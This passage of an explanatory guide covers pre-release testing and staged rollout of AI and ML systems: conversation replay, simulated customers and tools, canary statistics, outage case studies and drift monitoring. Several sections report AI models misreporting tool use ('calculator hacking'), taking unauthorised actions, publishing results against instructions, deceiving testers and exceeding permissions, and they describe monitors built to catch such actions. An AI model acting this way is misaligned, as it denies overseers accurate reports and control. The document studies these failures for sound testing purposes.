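Smaller declines also occur. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports on a system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatment. The system ran silently on 884 notes from May to July 2025. Its overall F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.76, lower than in tests on older records. The study attributes the drop to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients. The system's severity grades matched human review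 in 62% of notes.

In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development, including the kidney trial. They found that strong results on past data often did not hold up in later or outside tests. Exceptions included a model that stayed stable when researchers followed it in real time and hid its outputs from clinicians. The studies differed widely, came mostly from rich countries, and many were in radiology, so they can't show how often good results on past data will fail to hold up later or elsewhere.

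Silent trials also have no agreed method. El Arab and colleagues cite a 2026 scoping review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that the names used for silent trials and the details reported about them vary widely, and that healthcare has no formal guidance for them. A hospital that reads "we ran a silent trial" therefore has to ask how long the trial lasted, who was blind to the output and what counted as passing.

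### Replaying old conversations through a new chat model

A company with plenty of stored conversations can test a candidate much faster than live traffic allows. The most detailed public account comes from OpenAI, where Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used replay to forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave. Their method has five steps:

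1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add anything new to the list of known kinds, fix a grading procedure for each, and use the share of bad replies as a forecast of the rate after release.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

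The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 and tracked 20 categories, from hateful or sexual content to false claims about using a tool. The researchers removed identifying details automatically and used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts cover only the remaining traffic. If a shop excluded attachments in the same way, its test data would leave out every conversation in which a customer sends a photo of a broken lamp.

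OpenAI's existing safety tests include "challenging prompts", which are real requests that have led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared replay with challenging prompts on categories that both covered and whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, and challenging prompts did so in 54%.

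Those percentages stand for 12 and 7 cases out of 13. The methods differed on only five cases, and replay was right in all five. Three of the five concern extremist content, where the challenging prompts produced no failures from any model and so predicted no direction of change, which the study counts as a wrong prediction. The other two concern help with violent crime. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and challenging prompts in 16. Replay looks like the better guide, but the 38-point gap makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. A team also can't know before release which categories will change by 1.5 times.

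The forecasts of exact rates were often close. OpenAI's summary of its study *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The best example is lying about tools, which the previous model did in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 198 and the real figure was 207, so assuming no change would have given less than a third of the real rate.

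Yet across all 20 categories, replay did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. It was closer on 11 categories, but its average score on the researchers' main test was slightly worse. Many rates had barely changed, so the old rate was already a good prediction. Replay was closer on eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on three of the nine whose rates changed less.

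The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate had been 11.0, so assuming no change would have been more accurate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

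The researchers traced most of the large errors to the replay set-up by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The resulting rates should have matched live use, but for the worst categories they didn't, so the set-up must have differed from the live service. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they say they have since fixed. As with the kidney images, much of the trouble was in the system around the model. Any team can run the same check by replaying its current model on that model's own traffic, and confirming that the known rates come out about right before trusting a forecast for the candidate.

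The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the set-up and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. That protects against fitting the new forecasts to the outcomes, but they were still not made before launch. The original March forecasts of exact rates were not significantly better than the estimates from challenging prompts.

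Replay might also find problems that nobody had thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that their automatic search of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single example of a fairly common behaviour. Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When asked to sort conversations into real use and evaluation, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and close to 100% of traditional tests as evaluations.

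OpenAI says this method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages. If the shop's agent sends five replies in each conversation, a fault at that rate would still happen two or three times a day. The shop also needs tests that deliberately try to cause rare and serious failures, such as showing one customer another's data.

Replay also depends on the past resembling the future. People will ask a more capable model for different things, and the shop's traffic in December is very different from its traffic in June. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available. A firm with no logs can use public ones. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. WildChat consists of general chats with ChatGPT, so the shop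 would learn little from it about refunds.

### When the agent's tools change the world

Replay becomes difficult once the candidate uses tools, because the log contains only the results of the incumbent's calls. If the incumbent looked up order 118 but the candidate looks up order 119, the log won't contain the courier's answer for the candidate's query. Letting the candidate query and change the live system could cause the harm that the team is trying to prevent.

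The usual solution is a mocked tool, a stand-in that accepts the same requests as the real one and returns an invented reply in the same format. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate tool replies in about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with coding agents. They showed a second model, the judge, one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic stand-in, the judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the stand-in also had the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. This is good evidence that basic stand-ins aren't realistic enough, although a reply that looks real can still be wrong.

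Nubank, a digital bank, went further and simulated the customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank tests the agents that answer questions about card deliveries and replacements in Brazil. A simulator called Snowglobe generates customers, each with a problem and a writing style. They talk to the agent over several turns and react to what it says, which replayed traffic can't do. When the agent calls a tool that reads or changes customer records, Snowglobe intercepts the call and returns a made-up reply that fits that customer's story. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

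The bank starts each round with a specific hypothesis, for example that a new prompt will reduce unnecessary transfers to human staff. It runs the current version through the simulator to get a baseline, then runs each candidate under the same conditions and applies a pass mark it set beforehand. Candidates that pass can go to an A/B test, in which real customers get one version or the other at random.

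In one round, the baseline agent made unnecessary transfers in 22.4% of simulated conversations. Three of the four revisions did worse, at 28.8% to 34.0%, but no customers encountered them. The fourth reduced the rate to 16.0%. The simulations also exposed failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to read the model's tool requests. A batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes.

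In a live A/B test, customers finished a larger share of sessions without asking for a human when they used the new agent, 4.9 percentage points more than with the older card-delivery agent. The new agent's net promoter score (the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would warn others off) was 36.69 points higher. The bank then screened 29 configurations of freely downloadable models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and picked one to replace the model inside the agent. In the live test of that replacement, the share of sessions finished without a human rose by another 8.82 percentage points, with no clear change in customers' scores.

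In simulation, the chosen model failed at checking the status of a card or delivery in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. The team reduced these failures by reworking the prompt before any customer used the new model. This is perhaps the clearest benefit in the study, because a live test would have exposed customers to the same failures.

These results show that the new agents were better, but not how much of the improvement came from simulation. No second team built an agent without simulation for comparison, and the new agent also covered more kinds of request than the old one. The bank worked through new versions 4.8 times faster than before, but that compares a later project with an earlier one, so some of the speedup may come from experience. The share of sessions handled without human staff is also an imperfect measure, since a customer who leaves happy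 with a false promise may count as a success.

The simulated customers weren't very lifelike. They typically wrote 111 words in a conversation, while real customers wrote 19. Staff who read unlabelled transcripts correctly identified 35 of 50 simulated conversations and 42 of 50 real ones. Alcobaça and colleagues also compared scores from simulation and real traffic for four versions that the bank had already released. The best and worst versions were the same in both, but the middle two were swapped. The researchers call the correlation of 0.74 high, but one that size could easily arise by chance with only four versions. A simpler simulator, made by prompting a language model directly, ranked the best version last, so a team has to check its own simulator against versions whose live results it already knows.

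Mocking a tool leaves everything behind it untested. Alcobaça and colleagues list the behaviour of the real back-end systems, their speed, any lasting changes to records, and side effects. Suppose the shop's real refund function sometimes pays the customer and then times out before confirming. The agent sees an error, tries again and pays twice. A mocked function that always returns "refund issued" will never reveal this problem. Similarly, if the courier changes its file format, a mock will keep returning the old one, so the test won't show what happens with the new format.

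The shop can close part of this gap. It can collect real timeouts, errors and half-finished replies from its logs and make the mocked tools return them at realistic rates. It can also run a smaller set of conversations against a test copy of the payments system, with invented accounts and real refund software. A daily check that the mocked replies have the same format as the real ones would catch the courier's change. The final test of a refund tool still involves real money, so it should begin with few customers and a low limit.

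### Choosing a method

Replaying last week's conversations overnight is usually enough to test a change in wording that can't affect what the agent does. A replay takes few resources, and the team can repeat it after every edit. It is also the best way to estimate how often a chat model gives a particular kind of bad answer, provided that the current version gives such answers as often in replay as it does in real use.

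Shadow deployment takes more engineering than replaying old data. It is worth it when the risk comes from live conditions, such as a new data feed, a new server or a tight limit on response time, or when staff can check a classifier's answers within days. Replaying the Toronto hospital's old JPEGs would have missed the kidney model's problem, because the model would have scored excellently on them again. A shadow run of at least a week is sensible for a shop whose weekend customers differ from its weekday ones.

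Simulation suits an agent that works through several steps with tools that change records. It is also the only one of these methods that can test an agent for a job no earlier version has done, because there is no traffic to copy or store. If the shop has 20 combinations of model and prompt, simulation can narrow them to one or two, which then go through a shadow deployment with read-only tools. The canary then tests how customers react, which neither simulation nor shadow deployment can show.

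An urgent fix can't wait for a week of shadow testing. If the agent has begun misquoting the returns policy and an engineer has written a new prompt, the team can test it by replaying the conversations that went wrong, along with a few hundred ordinary ones to check that the fix hasn't broken something else. This takes about an hour, and the team can limit the harm in the meantime by restoring the old prompt.

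## Releasing in stages: sizes, waiting times and stop rules

Even if the shop's new agent has done well in replay and in shadow, the team still doesn't know how customers will respond to it or how well it will work with the real refund function. In a staged rollout, the team starts with a small canary and widens the release in steps. At each step, the new version has to run for a minimum time, called the soak period, and meet conditions that the team wrote beforehand. A stop rule is a condition that halts or reverses the rollout.

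### Who goes first

Many companies release first to their own staff, who report faults quickly and will forgive a mistake. Staff will find a broken login or a missing permission. But they know the refund policy and have no reason to cheat, so they rarely show how the agent handles confused or dishonest customers.

Volunteers are more varied, but people who sign up for an early version may be more patient than other customers, so their complaint rate may understate how many complaints a full release would bring. A trusted partner, such as a firm that orders supplies for twenty offices, can describe in detail what went wrong, and a contract can settle in advance who pays for mistakes. Customers chosen at random usually get the release after these groups. They never asked to take part, but only a random group gives a fair comparison with everyone else.

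Some companies also decide which customers get a release first by how much damage a failure would do. Cloudflare releases changes to one of its services to free customers first, and updates its most critical groups more slowly than the rest. That puts more of the risk on people who pay nothing, which many would call fair. Their traffic may differ from a bank's, though, so a release that works for them is weaker evidence that it will work for the bank. Similarly, the shop might keep orders above $500 away from the new agent until the last step, but it would then reach that step with no evidence of how the agent handles them.

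### Dividing the traffic

The software in front of the agent can assign versions at random by request, by session or by user. Assigning by request suits a classifier that handles each message independently. It would be a mistake for a support agent, because one version might tell a customer that no photo is needed and the other might then ask for one.

Assigning by session keeps each conversation on one version, but a customer who comes back the next day may get the other one. Assigning by user avoids this and lets the team see effects that build up over several visits, such as customers learning which story gets a refund.

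Assigning by user makes each conversation slightly less informative, because one person's conversations resemble each other. If every customer has two conversations whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, the team needs about 1.3 times as many conversations for the same precision. The shop should still assign by user. It can choose the version with a fixed calculation on the customer number, so that returning customers always get the same agent, and change the calculation for the next rollout so that the same people don't always go first.

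Even then the two groups can affect each other. If the new agent hands many more customers to human staff, the old agent's customers also wait longer for staff. Both groups become less happy, so comparing them understates the damage.

### How many conversations it takes to see a rare fault

A 1% canary gives the shop 1,000 conversations a day with the new agent. Suppose the agent has a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000. The chance that the fault appears on the first day is

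1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 10%

so a clean first day is almost no evidence that the fault is absent. For a 95% chance of at least one appearance, the team needs about 30,000 conversations, which takes 30 days at 1% or 3 days at 10%. As a shortcut, the team can multiply by three: a fault in one conversation out of *n* needs about 3*n* conversations. The same shortcut works backwards. After 30,000 conversations without a fault, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000.

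This assumes that someone notices the fault when it happens. If the shop's checks catch only half the cases, it needs 60,000 conversations.

A small first step protects customers from common faults, even though these figures might suggest starting at 10%. If one conversation in fifty ends in a wrong refund, a full release produces 83 wrong refunds an hour, a 10% release about eight and a 1% release fewer than one. If the team takes three hours to notice, the full release will have produced about 250 wrong refunds and the 1% release two or three. The size of the canary makes much less difference to the harm from a very rare fault. Such a fault occurs about once in 10,000 conversations however quickly they accumulate, so a larger canary mainly shortens the wait to find it.

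The shop can therefore start small to catch common faults cheaply and then widen the release to find rare ones:

| Stage | Conversations with the new agent | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of appearing | Wrong refunds an hour if one conversation in 50 goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for 2 days | 2,000 | 1 in 670 | 0.8 |
| 10% for 7 days | 70,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 8 |
| 50% for 3 days | 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 42 |
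| 100%, first 14 days | 1,400,000 | 1 in 470,000 | 83 |

The 50% stage is mostly there to expose load problems. Suppose the new agent passes an extra 2% of its conversations to human staff. At 10% of traffic, this means 200 more conversations a day, which the staff may handle without complaint. At full traffic it means 2,000, which would take 33 more people handling 60 conversations a day each. The model supplier's quota and the courier's lookup service can also be sufficient at 10% of traffic but not at full traffic.

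### Detecting a small rise in complaints

Some faults show up only as a change in a rate. Suppose 2.0% of conversations with the old agent lead to a complaint, and the team wants to know if the new agent has raised this to 2.5%. At full traffic that would mean 500 more complaints a day. The number of conversations needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.025 × 0.975) ÷ (0.025 − 0.020)² ≈ 14,000

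The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The second bracket measures how much the complaint counts vary by chance. In 14,000 conversations, the team would expect 280 complaints about the old agent and 350 about the new one.

Collecting the data takes two weeks at 1% of traffic and about a day and a half at 10%. If the team compares the canary with all the remaining traffic instead of an equal-sized group, it needs only about 7,700 canary conversations, or eight days at 1%. Detecting a smaller rise, to 2.25%, takes about 52,000 conversations in each group. A test with 80% power also misses one real rise in five, so a result of "no significant difference" doesn't prove that the new agent is no worse than the old one.

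### Looking at results before the end

The 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the team runs the test once, when all the data are in. Few teams can wait two weeks before checking the results, and they shouldn't when customers are at risk. But if the team tests after each tenth of the data and stops at the first significant result, it has ten chances to mistake random variation for a real difference. Even if the two agents are equally good, this will happen about 19% of the time.

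Watching many measures has a similar effect. With 20 unrelated measures, each tested at the 5% level, at least one will give a false alarm 64% of the time. Dividing the 5% among them is a simple correction, though it makes each test less sensitive.

Sequential tests allow for repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each one. With Pocock's method, a team that plans five equally spaced looks can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by requiring a result that chance would produce less than 1.6% of the time at any one look. If the rollout runs to the last look, it needs about 17,000 conversations in each group instead of 14,000.

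The O'Brien–Fleming method sets a very strict threshold at first and relaxes it later, so it needs hardly any extra data. But at the first of five looks, the difference must exceed 4.5 standard errors. The method suits a team waiting to confirm an improvement, while a team that wants to catch harm early is better off with Pocock's method, which uses the same threshold at every look.

Another kind of sequential test lets the team check the results after every conversation. The shop starts a score at 1, then multiplies it by 1.25 (2.5% divided by 2.0%) after each conversation with a complaint and by 0.9949 (97.5% divided by 98.0%) after each one without. If the score reaches 20, the team rolls back.

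The rule works because the score behaves like a fair bet. If the true complaint rate is still 2.0%, the average result of each step is

0.02 × 1.25 + 0.98 × 0.9949 ≈ 1

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A fair bet that starts at 1 has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20, however long it runs and however often anyone checks. If complaints have doubled to 4%, the score reaches 20 after roughly 750 conversations, less than a day at 1%. If they have risen to 2.5%, it takes about 5,000.

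This simple version depends on 2.0% being the right baseline. If a courier strike pushed complaints to 3% for both agents, the score would rise and the new agent would appear to cause the increase. A test that compares the two groups over the same days avoids this problem.

A false alarm delays the release by a few days, while a false pass exposes every customer to a worse agent. The shop can therefore reasonably tolerate extra false alarms on measures of harm. It is less justified in cutting a stage short because one morning's figures look good.

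### How long to wait

At full traffic the shop would collect 30,000 conversations in about seven hours, but finding some faults takes time as well as volume. Weekend customers may ask different questions from weekday customers. Anthropic's caching bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity. A customer whose refund never arrived may take two weeks to complain.

A stage should therefore have both a minimum number of conversations and a minimum time. The seven days at 10% in the shop's plan cover each day of the week once. If the team edits the prompt on the fifth day, the seven days start again, because the earlier conversations were with a different agent.

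An urgent fix may justify a much shorter soak. Half an hour at 10% gives about 200 conversations, enough to reveal a crash or a fault that affects one conversation in 70. If the fix stops a serious harm, the team can release it on that evidence, provided they keep checking for problems that take longer to appear.

Long rollouts also have drawbacks. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers at different companies. The work predates most of today's agents. Ten engineers described multi-stage releases, usually with one to four stages. An idea could take several months to go from first experiment to full release. By then, users had sometimes changed their behaviour so much that the idea no longer made sense, or the company had changed the business measure it wanted to improve. The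 engineers wanted to reject weak ideas at earlier stages, which is also a good reason for the shop to test cheaply offline first.

### Writing the stop rules

The alarms in the shop's failure plan track totals for the whole service, so they are nearly useless for a small canary. By day the shop issues 125 refunds an hour, and a 1% canary accounts for about one of them. If the new agent issued ten times as many refunds as it should, the total would rise only to about 136, well below the alarm threshold of 188. The team therefore has to monitor the canary's figures separately.

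Its stop rules for the 1% stage might be:

- If the agent shows one customer another's data, roll back at once.
- If three refund promises in a day have no matching ledger entry, switch off the new agent's refund tool and pause the rollout.
- If the complaint score reaches 20, roll back.
- If logs are missing for more than 5% of canary conversations, stay at this stage until the team has fixed the logging.

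The last rule is easy to leave out. Without it, a broken complaint counter looks like a perfect agent.

Customer approval shouldn't be enough to pass a stage, since the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had done well in an A/B test. The refund rate has a similar weakness, because customers like an agent that gives refunds too easily. The team needs at least one measure that gets worse when the agent is merely pleasing people, such as the share of refunds that staff judge to be wrong in a daily sample.

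Software can apply most of these rules faster than a person. Shankar and colleagues had expected companies to automate the move to the next stage, but found in interviews that engineers reviewed the figures themselves and approved each promotion, often after talking to product managers. Human approval seems right for the shop, because nobody loses much if a promotion waits until morning. The interviews describe how engineers worked and don't count the faults that each stage caught.

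### Data and configuration need stages too

A company can stage its software releases carefully and still send a bad file to everyone at once, as the security company CrowdStrike did on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of its sensor, the program that monitors a customer's computer for attacks, went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company also sent out frequent files that set which behaviour the sensor looked for, and these did not go through the same stages.

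One of those files crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike released it at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, but ten days passed before about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the file's format, which had 21 fields, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20 values. Tests missed this because they left the 21st field as a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. Four earlier releases also left that field as a wildcard, and their success was one reason CrowdStrike trusted the fifth, released in July. The July file was the first to use the 21st field, so the earlier releases provided no evidence about how the sensor would handle it.

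An affected computer crashed the next time Windows sent it a particular kind of notification. A canary of a few hundred machines would very probably have shown this within minutes. CrowdStrike has since added a canary and a series of wider "rings" for these files, with a waiting period after each promotion. It also lets customers choose when to receive the files.

The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 was similar. The change to the database permissions was gradual, but each new file for the bot-scoring model went to the whole network. Cloudflare explains that each file was good or bad depending on whether the change had reached the part of the database that built it, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. This made the fault harder to diagnose, and engineers suspected an attack. The first errors came at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was not flowing again until 14:30.

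Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare had a second outage, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers had been gradually raising a memory limit to protect customers from a newly found security flaw. An internal test tool couldn't handle the new limit, so they switched the tool off. Cloudflare says this second change went through a global configuration system with no gradual rollout. A team in a hurry is likely to skip the stages for this kind of change, because switching off something that no customer uses looks harmless.

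Both companies had reason to release files quickly, because attackers change their methods often and a file that waits a week may be useless. But waiting only a few minutes is enough to reveal a crash. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that packages configuration changes, releases them in steps, checks the network's health and can automatically reverse them. If a new file is unreadable, the software keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare's own estimate is that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it, which is believable given how the system works.

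The shop can put a new returns policy or a new prompt through the same steps as a new model. If a new price list fails its checks, the shop can usually keep using the last good one for an hour. But an old delivery file can make delivered parcels look lost, so if the courier's feed fails its checks, the agent should send refund requests to staff. Some changes, such as a legal change that takes effect for everyone at midnight, can't go out in stages. For these, the team has to rely on testing beforehand and a rollback it has already tried.

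### How AI laboratories choose their first users

For a large AI model, the early stages also limit the damage from an unexpected failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone on hard problems for long periods. OpenAI gave a limited internal group monitored access to it. The model took actions that its users had not authorised and that OpenAI's existing tests had not predicted, and the company paused access.

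OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep track of instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole series of actions, because each action can look acceptable alone. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In July 2026, several weeks after restoring access, it said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

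In this case, a limited release revealed something that tests had missed, and a pause followed. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because OpenAI gave no rates and replayed only situations it already knew about, and a model may act differently in a replay. The internal stage also did not contain every effect. In one case the model published its results outside the company, despite instructions to report them internally, and other people used them before OpenAI could withdraw them. Similarly, staff testing the shop's agent with the real refund tool would be spending real money.

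In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release. The company held back its largest planned training run while it studied smaller ones, in effect applying the logic of a canary release before there was a product.

GPT-6 Astra prompted some of this caution. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported the start of its release on 3 September. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI put a limited set of organisations first and promised access to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. OpenAI had rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it might find and exploit unknown weaknesses without human help. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber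 capabilities.

Widening access over several days gives a company time to notice ordinary faults. Limiting a hacking capability to trusted organisations is meant to keep it from criminals. A week without problems among those organisations does not make the capability any safer for criminals to have, so this second restriction has to depend on who the user is and what safeguards exist.

Later that month, OpenAI stopped the release of the next version before any outside user had it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had planned an October launch. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that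 the new version was also less likely to give up on difficult work, so it would have scored better on a measure of persistence alone.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The press reports don't include a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule written in advance stopped the release or managers decided at the end. Either way, the decision was expensive and public, which is some evidence that the company was willing to use its last check.

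OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Neither article says how the new model performed on the two problems that stopped GPT-6.1, which were acting without permission and misreporting its work.

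### When small fixes hide a larger fault

Staged release depends on learning from small failures, and a team can learn the wrong lesson from them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing its long-running model and publishing what happened, but he objected to the repair. He thought the separate failures all happened because the model put finishing its task ahead of following its instructions. He warned that a company that keeps patching in this way is "sitting on a time bomb", because tests and monitors built from past failures would catch familiar versions of that behaviour, but a more capable model would find new ones.

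OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, but Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the main problem. The published results can't settle this because they cover how many unwanted actions the safeguards caught. A fall in how many such actions the model attempted, especially in situations unlike the ones behind the new training, would be much better evidence that OpenAI had fixed the cause.

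The shop could face the same problem on a smaller scale. In the first canary, its agent refunds a customer who insists that a delivered parcel never came, so the team adds a line about delivered parcels to the prompt. In the second, a customer gets a refund by insisting that a lamp arrived broken, and the team adds a line about photographs. But the underlying fault may be that the agent gives in to anyone who insists. To find out, the team can set aside a varied group of test cases with insistent customers, never use them to write a fix, and check after each patch whether the agent still gives in.

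Repeated attempts also make the canary a weaker test. An agent that fails in one conversation out of a thousand has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 conversations without failing. If the team makes a small patch after each failed attempt but doesn't fix the fault, the agent has a 75% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The shop can guard against this by counting attempts and requiring a longer clean run after each failure. After a third failure of the same general kind, the team should stop patching and redesign that part of the agent.

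## Detecting drift in the data a model receives

A system can pass every stage of a rollout and still get worse later, because customers, products and couriers keep changing. This drift is easiest to measure when a model's inputs and outputs are numbers or categories. Measuring changes in the text a language model writes requires other methods.

Suppose the shop uses a small model to choose which refunds its staff should check. The agent issues about 2,160 refunds a day. For each one, the model reads 200 features, such as the order value, the days since delivery and the courier's status code, and estimates the chance that the shop should not have paid.

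### Kinds of drift

Input drift, or covariate shift, is a change in how often different inputs occur. In December, more orders are gifts and the average order costs more. A refund on a $150 order is no more suspicious than it was in June, but the model may misclassify it if the training data included few orders of that size.

The frequency of outcomes can also drift, which statisticians call label shift. If word spreads that refunds are easy to get and the share of wrongful claims rises from 2% to 4%, a model trained on the old share will tend to underestimate the risk that a claim is wrongful.

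Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, a refund on day 45 that used to be wrong becomes correct. The inputs may look the same as before, so a test on inputs alone can't find the change. Hospitals face this when doctors adopt new treatment guidelines, which the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) lists as one cause of drift.

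Some drift does no harm because neither the right decisions nor the model's decisions change. Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* calls this "virtual drift". For example, if a clothing brand adds fifty winter coats to its range, a model that already avoids recommending heavy clothes to customers in the tropics will still be right.

Faults in data delivery can look like drift in the world. *Validation is not enough* (2026), a study of hospital AI, has a category for changes in the availability, timing or meaning of data, and uses missing and late inputs as indicators. Late inputs can be dangerous. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. The model's risk estimate fell as a patient's last laboratory result aged from under two hours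 to over 22, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The shop should therefore monitor the age of the courier's records as well as their contents.

### Setting up a drift monitor

A team that wants to detect input drift has five things to choose:

1. A reference period, when the system was working well. A 2024 statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, suggests recording the inputs at the time a hospital accepts a model. The original training data would often be a poor choice, because the buyer of a commercial model rarely has access to them.
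2. A window, meaning the batch of new cases to compare with the reference. A day gives the shop 2,160 refunds, while an hour at night gives only 20.
3. A statistic that measures the difference between the two.
4. A threshold at which the alarm sounds.
5. An action, with a named person to take it.

The reference period is hard to choose. If the shop compares December with November, it will get an alarm every year. If it compares December with the previous December, it will also pick up every product added since then. A reference that moves forward each week adapts to the seasons but can miss slow drift, because each week differs only slightly from the one before. The shop can keep both a fixed reference and a moving one.

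### Two common statistics

The population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to monitor credit scores, divides a feature's values into bins and compares the share of cases in each:

PSI = Σ (new share − reference share) × ln(new share ÷ reference share)

The Σ means adding up the results for all the bins, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the shop sorts refunds by order value into four bins that each held 25% of refunds in the reference period. The shares are now 15%, 25%, 25% and 35%. The middle bins contribute nothing, so

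PSI = (0.15 − 0.25) × ln(0.6) + (0.35 − 0.25) × ln(1.4) ≈ 0.051 + 0.034 = 0.085

The first alarm level is customarily 0.1, so this change would not trigger it. Yet a tenth of the refunds, about 216 a day, have in effect moved from the cheapest orders to the most expensive.

PSI is even less sensitive to rare categories. If the share of refunds with the courier status "lost" rises from 1% to 3%, the index is only 0.022, although the increase could be the first sign of a broken feed. An empty bin makes the logarithm undefined, so software usually adds a tiny share to it, and the size of that share affects the result.

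The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic needs no bins. For every value x, it compares the share of cases at or below x in the two periods, and takes the largest gap:

D = max |F_new(x) − F_reference(x)|

In the example, the running totals at the bin edges were 25%, 50% and 75%, and are now 15%, 40% and 65%, so the largest gap at those edges is 0.10. With 2,160 refunds in each period, chance alone would produce a gap above 0.041 only 5% of the time, so a KS test at the 5% level would flag the change, which PSI did not. With 200 refunds in each period, the limit is 0.136 and the test would miss the same change. With 100,000, the limit is 0.006 and the test would flag differences too small to matter. The KS test measures how strong the evidence for a change is, while PSI is meant to measure how large the change is, so it makes sense to look at both. The KS test also requires values with a natural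 order, so it can't be used on courier codes.

### False alarms from many features

If the shop tests each of its 200 features every day at the 1% level, it should expect two false alarms a day. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

In practice, many features move together, as order value and refund value do, so false alarms come in clusters. They still average two a day, but some days have none and others have ten. Real but harmless changes, such as a weekend sale, add more alarms.

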